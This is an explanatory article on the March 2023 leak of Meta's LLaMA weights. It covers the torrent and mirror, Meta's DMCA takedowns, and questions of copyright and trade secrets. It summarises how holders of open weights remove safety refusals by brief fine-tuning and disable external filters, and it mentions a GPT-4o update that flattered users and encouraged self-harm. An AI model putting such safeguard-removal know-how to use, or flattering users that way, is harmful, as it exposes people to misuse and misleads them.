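# Leaked AI model weights, from Meta's LLaMA in 2023 to Mistral's Miqu

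## Model weights and the ways developers restrict them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. The developer stores them as files, and anyone who has the files can run the model with a short program on their own hardware, without asking the developer. Companies that train large language models therefore choose who gets the weights. Some keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model, some send them to approved applicants, and some post them for anyone to download. Restricted weights sometimes leak. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had offered only to approved applicants, appeared online. In January 2024, the weights of a model by the French company Mistral also appeared online, under the name Miqu.

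To run a language model, a program converts the user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of numbers called weights in successive layers, and calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next. The program is short and often public. Nearly everything that makes one model different from another is in the weights, including its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to decline certain requests.

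### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

Training starts with the weights set to random numbers. The program guesses the next word in a piece of text, and a training algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. This repeats over an enormous body of text. For the largest LLaMA model, which has 65.2 billion weights, the text contained about 1.4 trillion words and word fragments. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that this model's final training run took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, or 1,022,362 processor-hours. They estimated that developing all four LLaMA models used the same number of processors for about five months. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more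 than 100 experts.

A copy costs almost nothing by comparison. Its size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, so a model with 65 billion weights takes up about 130 GB. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer that in a little under three hours. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model takes up about 33 GB.

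Real files are slightly larger. The *llama 65b GGUF* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing weights, offers converted copies of the model, and the 4-bit versions take up between 36.8 and 39.4 GB. They are larger because the format also stores scaling numbers, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight or a little more. Some sources, including Debian's copy of the documentation for llama.cpp (a popular program for running models at home), list the original model at 120 GB. This is probably the same 130 GB in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% bigger.

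Models have grown a great deal since LLaMA. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights and 1.56 TB. That is roughly 4.5 bits per weight, and about 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA. The files still fit on one 2 TB consumer drive, but running such a model takes far more memory and processing power than a home computer has.

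### What the holder of the files can do

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, so the company can log the request, block it or close the account that sent it. If someone runs a private copy, nobody else sees the requests or can cut off access.

External filters, which check a model's inputs and outputs, are the easiest safeguards to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable because the user can run the model without them. Removing refusals trained into the weights takes a little more work, and the holder does it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report from earlier research that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that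 an attacker can prompt the model to write them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of public text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

Most people lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but Tse and colleagues describe how a capable team can remove them once and republish the altered model for ordinary users to download. They also concede that keeping weights private does not fully protect a model, since customers have used official fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models.

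A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights it has published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that year and which, by Casper and colleagues' count, is downloaded over 3 million times a month.

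### Forms of access, and what counts as a leak

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can access to one whose weights, training data and code are free for any use. The most important distinction for the history of leaks is between levels at which outsiders send requests to the model and levels at which they have the model's files.

Users of a hosted model do not receive its weights, which stay on machines that the developer controls or rents. They use the model through a chat window or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model remotely.

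A model is called open-weight when its developer posts the weights for anyone to download. People often loosely call these models "open source", but most developers keep the training data and code private, and many attach conditions to the licence.

A gated release lies between hosted access and an open download. The developer reviews applications and sends the weights to approved applicants under a licence that limits what they may do with them. Meta released LLaMA this way. Technically, a gated release has more in common with an open download, even though it looks like a milder form of hosted access, because each approved applicant receives the same complete files that a public page would have supplied. Only the licence and the recipients' good faith prevent them from sharing the files, and the developer must rely on one more person with each approval.

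Developers can widen access to a model in steps before releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example in a framework written jointly by Z.AI and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered broader access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. With this approach, a developer can still correct problems that surface before the weights are released.

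A leak occurs when weights become available to people the developer has not authorised to have them. An approved recipient may pass them on, an employee may take them outside the organisation, or an intruder may steal them. An open release is not a leak, even if the developer later regrets it, because the developer has authorised everyone to have the weights.

In a withdrawn release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights openly and later takes them down. People who downloaded them in the meantime did so with permission, and their copies still work. Withdrawals are a useful comparison for leaks because in both cases more copies are in circulation than the developer wants.

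Unauthorised use of a hosted model also bypasses a control, but it differs from a leak because the weights stay with the company. A thief may use another customer's password, or a user may write prompts that get around the model's refusals. Once the company notices, it can cancel the password or change the filter, and the intruder has no copy of the model to keep using.

### How copies get smaller, change and travel

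Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest 4-bit scheme of llama.cpp, the program takes 32 weights at a time, picks one scale for the group, and replaces each weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7, which the program later reads back as 0.14. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested 13 such formats on Llama 3.1 8B, a later and much smaller Meta model. One 4-bit version was 71% smaller than the original, and its average over five benchmarks fell only from 69.47 to 69.17. The most compressed 3-bit version saved another 6 percentage points of space, but its average fell to 65.49, and its largest loss was about 9 points on a test of multi-step arithmetic. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance of the rounding error, which is why quality declines slowly at first and then quickly.

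Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset to change its behavior. The same procedure can teach a model a minority language or remove its refusals. Even a little fine-tuning can have a large effect. In a single brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on written instructions and raised its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.4% to 68.9%. But fine-tuning every weight of a big model needs far more memory than running it, and produces a new set of files as large as the originals.

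Low-rank adapters avoid both problems. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. A table of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a size the largest LLaMA uses, has 67 million entries. If the thin tables are 8 numbers wide, B and A have 131,072 entries between them, about 0.2% as many. For GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, adapters cut the file to be saved from 350 GB to 35 MB. An adapter does nothing without the base model, but people who already have a copy can trade adapters without sending the weights again. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) combined adapters with 4-bit quantisation to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB processor. Its best models took 24 hours to fine-tune, compared with the million processor-hours of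 LLaMA's original training.

A torrent is a way of sharing files in which downloaders pass pieces to one another. The person who creates the torrent divides the data into pieces and lists a checksum for each, so that every recipient's program can confirm a piece is genuine no matter who sent it. Shutting down one computer doesn't stop the others from sharing. If people lose interest and stop sharing, however, there may be a piece that nobody online has, and new downloaders can't complete the file without it.

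A magnet link is a line of text that identifies a torrent by a checksum of its description. A torrent program uses the link to find other participants through a directory stored across their computers, then downloads the description and files from them. The link is short enough to post in a chat message. Deleting the message makes the torrent harder to find, but participants can still share the files.

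### Three claims in the word "irreversible"

Writers on the subject agree that publishing weights is irreversible. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, wrote that there is no "undo" function. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use among five distinctive properties of open weights. The same applies to leaked weights once they are widely available. However, "irreversible" can mean at least three different claims, some stronger than others.

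Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, there seems to be no way to delete every copy. Bengio and colleagues wrote of deliberate releases that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The same is true of leaks, because copies sit on private disks and on other hosts. A developer might still be able to contain a leak if it catches it while only one known person has the weights.

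Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can make model weights harder to get by taking models down. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judge this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Casper and colleagues likewise accept that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible. How much less will depend on how many mirrors (further copies on other hosts) exist, how willing hosts are to act and how quickly the developer responds.

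The last claim is that nobody can take back the advantage a leak gave. By the time a developer reacts, people may have built derivatives and software, and rivals may have learned from the design. Removing the original files undoes none of this. But the advantage can also shrink without a recall as openly available models catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap persists, much of a leaked frontier model's advantage over free alternatives will last months rather than decades. A recall that only slows the model's spread during those months could still be worthwhile, though it would not undo what people did with the model in the meantime.

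## How LLaMA leaked in March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and within a week it had leaked online. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described four language models, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Anyone could download the code that ran them, but Meta released the weights only to applicants it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

Meta said it would consider applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial laboratories. Few outsiders could afford to train such a model, and Meta wanted to give them access so they could study problems such as bias and false statements. It restricted access to the weights "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

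Touvron and colleagues posted instructions with the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, telling applicants to fill in a Google form. Applicants whom Meta approved received an email with a signed URL, a web address containing a code that the server accepts as proof of permission. They pasted the URL into a short script, download.sh, which fetched the files. The server didn't check who was using the URL, so it worked for anyone who had it.

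According to The New York Times (2023), the Paris researchers who built LLaMA wanted to make it open source, but Meta's legal and policy teams objected that people would misuse it and Meta would take the blame. Mark Zuckerberg decided in late January to move quickly. The newspaper reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

Some of the 4,000 may have received access only after the leak, but it is hard to keep files within a group that large. If each recipient had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98%. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 33%. It is also unclear how carefully Meta chose recipients. The Guardian's *Will Meta’s massive leak democratise AI* (2023) mentions complaints that the selection favoured Westerners, while The Decoder's *Meta's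 LLaMA leak* cites Reddit users who said Meta gave access without much questioning.

### How good the model was for its time

LLaMA was very good for its size by the standards of early 2023. Touvron and colleagues found that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, this smaller LLaMA scored 46.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4%, somewhat below two leading private models, DeepMind's Chinchilla (67.5%) and Google's PaLM (69.3%). One of OpenAI's models had the highest score, 77.4%. But the largest LLaMA beat PaLM on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores, with about an eighth as many weights.

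Models larger than LLaMA were already public, including BLOOM, with about 175 billion weights. But Touvron and colleagues judged none of the open models competitive with Chinchilla, and some were far behind. GPT-NeoX, for example, scored 33.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Anyone who got hold of LLaMA therefore had a model much closer to the private ones than any they could legally download. LLaMA was still weak by later standards, as its largest version solved only 23.7% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval test at the first attempt.

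### From 4chan to Meta's own project page

The leak began on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a long-running thread about chatbots. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user named llamanon posted a torrent of the smallest and largest models there at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday 3 March. Time zones alone don't explain the difference, because 9:45 pm in India was late Thursday morning in New York. The American outlets may have used the day the link spread, or the Indian magazine may have the time wrong.

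Someone then opened a pull request on LLaMA's GitHub project, proposing a change that anyone could read and Meta could accept or reject. The change would have replaced Meta's Google form with the torrent, according to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*. Analytics India Magazine reported the pull request's title as "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". A commenter under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* linked to it as pull request 73.

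The joke had a technical basis, since a torrent reduces traffic to the original host. Visitors could copy the torrent link from the pull request even if Meta never accepted it. 80 Level attributed the pull request to the leaker, but anyone who had seen the 4chan post could have submitted it. A second pull request offered another set of weights.

Several people checked whether the files in the 4chan torrent were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched. Other researchers who had downloaded the leaked files also told the outlet they were genuine. The independent researcher Shawn Presser made a stricter check by downloading the weights from Meta's own server and then opening the 4chan torrent with those files already in place. The torrent program began sharing them immediately without downloading anything,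 which meant that every piece matched the torrent's checksums.

### Presser's shortcut

Presser could download from Meta because the leaker had accidentally included a personal download link in the torrent. Presser, who had earlier assembled Books3, one of the book collections in LLaMA's training data, described this in an interview with The Verge and posted the transcript on GitHub as shawwn (2023). The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found the link in the leaker's download script. The link still worked, and the files downloaded from Meta at 220 MB/s.

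Presser published a script that used the link and announced it on Twitter. About two hours later, the link stopped working. Presser (2023) noted in *llama-dl* at 2:43 am US Central time that weekend that Facebook had closed it. The timing suggests that Meta reacted to the publicity, although signed links often expire by themselves. If Analytics India Magazine has the right time for the 4chan post, the link had by then been public for at least 40 hours.

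Presser was with friends when the link went down, and left to set up a mirror. Giving away files this large is usually expensive, because most hosting companies charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers. At 5 cents per gigabyte, for example, one full set of LLaMA would cost about $12 to send, and a thousand sets about $12,000. Presser copied the weights to R2, a storage service without this charge from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and changed the script to use the new address. In the interview, Presser said the work took 90 minutes. The announcement of the finished mirror appeared on the project page at 3:58 am, 75 minutes after the note about the closed link, which fits if the copying began a little before that note.

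The full set was 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 GB. That is about what a complete set should take up, since the four models have 117.4 billion weights in total and 2 bytes per weight comes to 234.8 GB. The transfer times are the full set's size divided by the speed of each route.

| Route | Speed | Time for 235 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as described in the interview | at most 4.1 MB/s | more than 16 hours |
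| Torrent, as recorded on 4 March | 11 MB/s | 5.9 hours |
| Leaker's link, top speed | 220 MB/s | 18 minutes |
| Leaker's link, full download as timed | 203 MB/s | 19 minutes |
| Presser's mirror, full download as timed | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |
| Any route, over a 100-megabit home connection | 12.5 MB/s at most | at least 5.2 hours |

The two torrent speeds probably differ because a torrent gets faster as more people share it. Presser, again writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, timed the mirror from a server in Chicago. Closing the link turned a 19-minute download into a 98-minute one, after a gap of just over an hour during which the torrent was still running. Home users lost even less, because few had connections fast enough to benefit from 220 MB/s.

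Presser's announcement of the mirror had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview on 6 March. Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, but gave no count. Most of the timings also come from Presser alone, though the notes on the project page were written on the night itself and broadly agree with the interview.

### Why the first users were disappointed

Many of the first people to try the leaked model thought it was bad. Meta had trained LLaMA to continue text but, unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, had not fine-tuned it for conversation. A user who asked "What's the theory of relativity?" might get a poor reply, so Presser advised typing the start of an answer, such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is", for the model to complete.

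Presser also blamed the settings in Meta's sample code. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely words, and Presser thought Meta's default of 0.8 was too high. The code also lacked a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once the model has used them, so the output tended to repeat itself. Presser changed these settings, shared the new code and judged the results close to GPT-3's. This was one user's impression, based largely on prompts about *Star Trek*, but it was consistent with the benchmarks.

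Hardware was a bigger obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own a machine that could run the largest version. But by 5 March, a user of the forum Hacker News had quantised that version to 8 bits per weight and was running it on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour. Software for running LLaMA on ordinary laptops followed within days.

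### What the link revealed about the leaker

Some people guessed that a Meta employee had leaked the model. Presser thought an approved applicant was more likely, because the link in the torrent was the kind Meta sent to applicants. He supposed that Meta had a list of every link it had issued and could look for the one in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had included the identifier to trace leakers.

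A match would have given Meta the name on an application, but not proof of who posted the torrent, since the applicant might have shared the link with a colleague or lost control of an email account. The leaker could also have avoided a match by deleting the script, a small text file, because the identifier was in it and, as far as anyone has shown, not in the weights. A developer can in principle alter each recipient's weights very slightly so that any copy can be traced. Di Ferrante's comparison suggests that Meta didn't do this, provided that the official files in the comparison came through a different application from the leaker's.

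Tracing the leaker would not have stopped the copying. Meta could cancel the link that allowed downloads from its server, but people who already had the files no longer needed the link.

Nobody appears to have named the leaker publicly. Meta refused to discuss the files' origin with The Verge, and nine months later The New York Times wrote only that "someone" had put LLaMA on 4chan. Meta may well know whose link it was, but it has not said so or announced any action against that person.

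### Meta's first statement

Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson wrote that the company had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The spokesperson defended the policy, writing that "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Meta was already asking websites to remove copies, but it gave no sign that it would stop sending weights to applicants.

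Meta's word "tried" understated what had happened, since the attempt had succeeded, and the balance Meta described no longer existed. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". He argued that most of the public still couldn't easily use it, while any malicious person who looked for it could. This was fair in the first week, when running the model took some skill, but it became less true as the software improved. Biderman worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make developers less willing to share models at all.

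In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to keep the weights from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or on machines it controlled. Either would have kept the files with Meta, though researchers would have had less freedom to examine and change the model.

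## Meta's attempts to remove the leaked copies

Meta could do little about the torrent, which had no central host, so it went after websites that helped people find the files, starting with Hugging Face. On 4 March 2023, someone opened a pull request on LLaMA's GitHub project with links to copies of the weights on Hugging Face. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the linked repositories, calling them unauthorised distribution, and Hugging Face complied. Mistral did not demand removal when one of its models leaked ten months later.

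Removing the copies on Hugging Face was probably the most useful step Meta took, because many people look there first for a model. But the requests covered only the repositories Meta had listed. Anyone who already had the files could upload them again under another name, and the torrent was still running.

### A notice against a script

Two weeks later, on 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a DMCA notice, a request under US copyright law that a hosting company remove infringing material. The notice, sent through a contractor called OpSec Online, listed only the address of llama-dl, the repository with Shawn Presser's download script (Meta, 2023). OpSec identified the copyrighted work only by linking to Meta's announcement of the model. It asked GitHub to cut off access and take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. GitHub had complied by the next day.

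An archived listing of Presser's repository, shawwn/llama-dl, shows two files: a page of notes and the script. The script fetched LLaMA's weights from Presser's mirror at Cloudflare, which the notice doesn't mention, so taking down the repository left the weights untouched. The takedown would have broken the command in Presser's notes, because that command downloaded the script from GitHub before running it. People who had saved the script could still use it or post it elsewhere.

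The notice could still have had a legal basis, because the DMCA also covers services that direct users to infringing material, and OpSec complained of "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting. But a notice to Cloudflare would have targeted the files themselves, and Meta may have sent one separately.

GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories: llama-dl and 402 forks, which are copies that other users had made under their own accounts. According to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, it normally leaves forks alone unless the copyright owner has checked and listed them. For networks of more than 100 repositories, however, it may accept a sworn statement that the owner has looked at a representative number and believes all or most of them infringe. OpSec copied GitHub's suggested wording for that statement into the notice.

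The figure of 403 is the number of forks of llama-dl, not of leaked models. Each fork was a copy of two small text files, made with one click. Some people who forked it probably never downloaded LLaMA, and many who ran the script would have had no reason to fork it.

### How a notice and a counter-notice work

GitHub had a strong incentive to comply without looking into Meta's claim. The DMCA protects hosting companies from liability for what their users post, as long as they follow its procedure for removing material. A host that ignores a valid notice risks losing this protection, and GitHub points out that a single claim of infringement could then cost up to $150,000 in statutory damages. GitHub therefore checks that a notice contains the required statements and leaves the two sides to settle whether the claim is correct. The fact that GitHub and Hugging Face complied is not evidence that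 Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

The sender of a complaint must identify the work and the material that infringes it, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. If the complaint covers only part of a repository, GitHub gives the user about one business day to make changes. If it covers the whole repository, as Meta's did, GitHub disables the repository promptly.

The user can then send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the host removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the user must also accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and legal papers from the complainant. GitHub publishes the counter-notice, with personal details removed, and passes it on to the complainant. GitHub restores the material unless the complainant shows within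 10 to 14 days that it has filed a lawsuit.

A company can easily send a takedown notice, but a counter-notice forces it to choose between suing and giving up. The user who files a counter-notice takes a bigger personal risk, since it in effect invites the company to sue. This probably discourages many people who would have a good defence.

Senders of takedown notices also run some risk, because US law makes them liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes. *Sending DMCA notices about uncopyrightable work might be willful blindness, or not* (Tushnet, 2025) describes a dispute about 3D-printing files for a cube. The cube's designer had sent takedown notices as its copyright owner, and did not retract them after the US Copyright Office refused to register the design because it was a useful article. That refusal became relevant to whether the designer had acted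 in good faith. Meta faced less risk in March 2023 because the copyright status of model weights was an open question, and a company can believe in good faith in a claim that later proves wrong.

### Presser's draft reply

Presser published a draft counter-notice dated 31 March 2023. A chatbot seems to have written it, since the published text opens with an instruction to draft a reply "on the basis that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable", and the spaces for a name and address are still blank. The draft's four arguments vary in quality.

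It starts with the claim that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain. This treats anything that anyone can read as if nobody owned it. Most web pages are under copyright, and LLaMA's data also included Books3, which Presser himself had compiled. Even if all the data had been free to use, Meta could still have a copyright in what it made from the data, as the translator of an ancient poem has in the translation.

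The draft is more persuasive when it argues that neural networks learn facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* similarly warns people considering a complaint that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable. But an encyclopedia also consists of facts, and copyright protects its wording. To win on this point, Presser would have had to show that weights contain nothing comparable to wording.

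The next argument relies on the merger doctrine. If an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, copyright doesn't protect the expression, because protecting it would give the owner control of the idea as well. According to the draft, LLaMA's weights and the information in them have merged in this way. That seems doubtful, because training the same network again from different random numbers would produce different weights that worked about as well. Meta's numbers are only one of very many ways to store roughly the same knowledge. However, nobody at Meta chose these numbers over the alternatives for the way they expressed anything.

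Finally, the draft describes the weights as functional, produced by mathematical processes rather than creative expression. US copyright law excludes systems, processes and methods of operation, but it protects computer programs, which are also functional. Being functional therefore doesn't by itself exclude the weights from copyright protection.

### Whether anyone owns a copyright in weights

The draft only touches on what may be the best argument against Meta, that the weights have no human author. US copyright protects works in which a person has made at least a few creative choices. A training algorithm calculated LLaMA's weights, and nobody chose any of them individually. The expense of a million processor-hours would not help Meta either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

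Meta could reply that its researchers chose which sources to train on and in what proportions, how to design the network and when to stop training. Copyright law requires very little creativity, and it doesn't require authors to control every detail of a work, just as a photographer doesn't control every detail of a photo. Meta could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, since US law defines a program as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result.

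The comparison is difficult because a photograph shows how the photographer framed it. It is much harder to find anything in a file of weights that expresses the researchers' choices, even though those choices affected every number. Developers can more easily claim copyright in the code that runs a model, because people wrote it, but Meta had itself published LLaMA's code.

As of late 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer owns a copyright in its model's weights. The best-known lawsuit about LLaMA, *Kadrey v. Meta*, concerned copyright in the books Meta used to train it. A group of authors sued over that training and, as Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* recounts, also claimed that the model itself was a derivative work of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the derivative-work claim in November 2023. According to BakerHostetler's *Kadrey v. Meta*, he later ruled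 for Meta on fair use because the authors had not presented meaningful evidence that training harmed the market for their books.

Several commentators found it ironic that Meta had trained on other people's copyrighted work without permission and then used copyright to protect the resulting weights. Meta could be within its rights on both counts, since training could be fair use and still produce a new work that belongs to Meta. But the more a company stresses that a model only learns facts and patterns from books, the harder it is to describe the weights as creative expression.

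### How the dispute with GitHub ended

Presser seems to have won by default. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising an early 2024 Business Insider report, says that the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't cover the material. GitHub restored the material, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. This account is second-hand, and the counter-notice Presser filed may have differed from the draft. But it is supported by a later listing on SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, which still included llama-dl by shawwn three years after the project's creation, with 4,143 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

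If Presser filed on the date in the draft, GitHub would have restored llama-dl around mid-April under its timetable, after about three weeks offline. It is unclear whether the 402 forks were also restored, since each belonged to a different user.

Meta has not explained why it let the deadline pass, but it had little to gain from a lawsuit. Winning would have removed a script but not the torrent. Meta also risked a ruling that weights are not copyrightable, which could have weakened the position of every company that keeps its models private. In the notes to llama-dl, shawwn had predicted that Facebook would also risk its reputation in machine learning if it pursued people for using what it advertised as "open source".

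### Licences and trade secrets

Besides claiming copyright, Meta could have sued an approved applicant for breaking the non-commercial licence. This might have worked against the leaker if Meta could prove who that was. It would not have worked against people who downloaded the torrent, because they had never agreed to the licence. They needed Meta's permission only if Meta had some other right in the weights, such as copyright. Much of the licence's force outside the original group of researchers therefore depended on whether copyright covered the weights, which was unresolved.

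A licence can deter people without a court ruling. shawwn warned users that Facebook's lawyers might contact them once they started charging for access to LLaMA. Hobbyists have much less to lose than a business, which has an address, investors, and customers who may ask where its model came from. Meta has continued to send legal notices about its models, including one in 2026 to a project called Heretic over derivatives of later Llama models, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

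Presser also conceded that it might be illegal to knowingly use a private download link meant for someone else. If so, Meta would have had a complaint against people who downloaded the files from its own server while the leaker's link worked, but not against anyone who used the torrent or the mirror.

Trade secret law fits weights better than copyright in one respect, because it doesn't require a human author or creativity. In the United States, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue people who obtain it by improper means, as well as people who use it when they know, or should know, that someone else obtained it that way. Many of those who downloaded LLaMA knew it had leaked.

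To win a trade secret claim, Meta would first have had to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. A company can share a secret with many people if they promise to keep it, but a court would probably have scrutinized a release to thousands of researchers, particularly if the vetting was as light as some users said. Meta had also described LLaMA's design and training data in a paper, so only the weights were left to protect.

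The larger problem is that a trade secret ends once it becomes generally known, even through theft. The owner can still sue the thief but can no longer stop other people from using the information. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order to stop posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs and revealed how their protection worked. The court reasoned that so many people had posted the program before the order that the information had probably ceased to be secret. It added that a posting need not destroy a secret if it is too obscure or brief for competitors to learn of it.

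This exception could help a developer that catches a leak within hours, but it would have been of little use to Meta. By 6 March, when Meta sent its requests to Hugging Face, the press had covered the leak, the torrent had been public for at least three days, and Presser believed that thousands of people had the model. Removing copies after that could make LLaMA less convenient to get but could hardly restore its secrecy.

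Hugging Face still hosts unofficial copies of LLaMA despite the removals. One set of converted files for the largest version uses GGUF, a format llama.cpp's developers introduced in August 2023, so someone must have uploaded it at least five months after Hugging Face took down the first copies.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, sent Zuckerberg a letter with nine questions and asked for answers by 15 June. They asked how Meta had vetted researchers, what it had done to track the model's distribution and limit the damage, whether it had changed its policy on sharing models, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data. They also requested copies of any takedown notices.

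The senators blamed Meta more than the leaker. They wrote that the company "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely, and that it appeared not to have made any meaningful assessment of the risk. They also doubted that "leak" fully described what had happened, since Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. To show how few safeguards LLaMA had, they compared its response with ChatGPT's when each was asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison was a little unfair, because Meta had released LLaMA for research and had not trained it to refuse requests, but it did show what kind of model people had gained access to.

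In the letter, the senators acknowledged that public access can help researchers find and fix flaws, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But they argued that, at least for now, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively when people abused them.

Meta doesn't appear to have published a reply. VentureBeat asked Zuckerberg about the letter for *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but he declined to comment. At a company meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". His statement didn't answer any of the nine questions, but it suggested that Meta would not become more restrictive soon.

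Most of the experts whom VentureBeat interviewed sided with Meta. Several had an interest in the outcome, including the heads of two companies working on open-source AI. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk because it was smaller and less capable than the largest private models. He also pointed out that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a model with 40 billion weights that he considered better than LLaMA. He therefore thought LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of such models.

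For the reason Manning gave, a recall could also have had only a limited effect. Even if Meta had deleted every copy of LLaMA in March, people would have had a comparable model to download by June. The leak may still have made a difference, because three months was long enough for people to build a great deal on LLaMA.

### The change to Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially, though those with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission. Meta's *Llama 2* page described it as accessible to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". This was close to an open release, unlike the one in February, when Meta had required people to fill in a form and had approved requests case by case.

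It is not known whether the leak caused this change. The leak had shown that Meta's approval process could not keep weights private, and Meta may have concluded that it had the drawbacks of an open release without much of the benefit. The leak may also have weakened the internal objection that openness would lead to misuse, since anyone could already get the original model.

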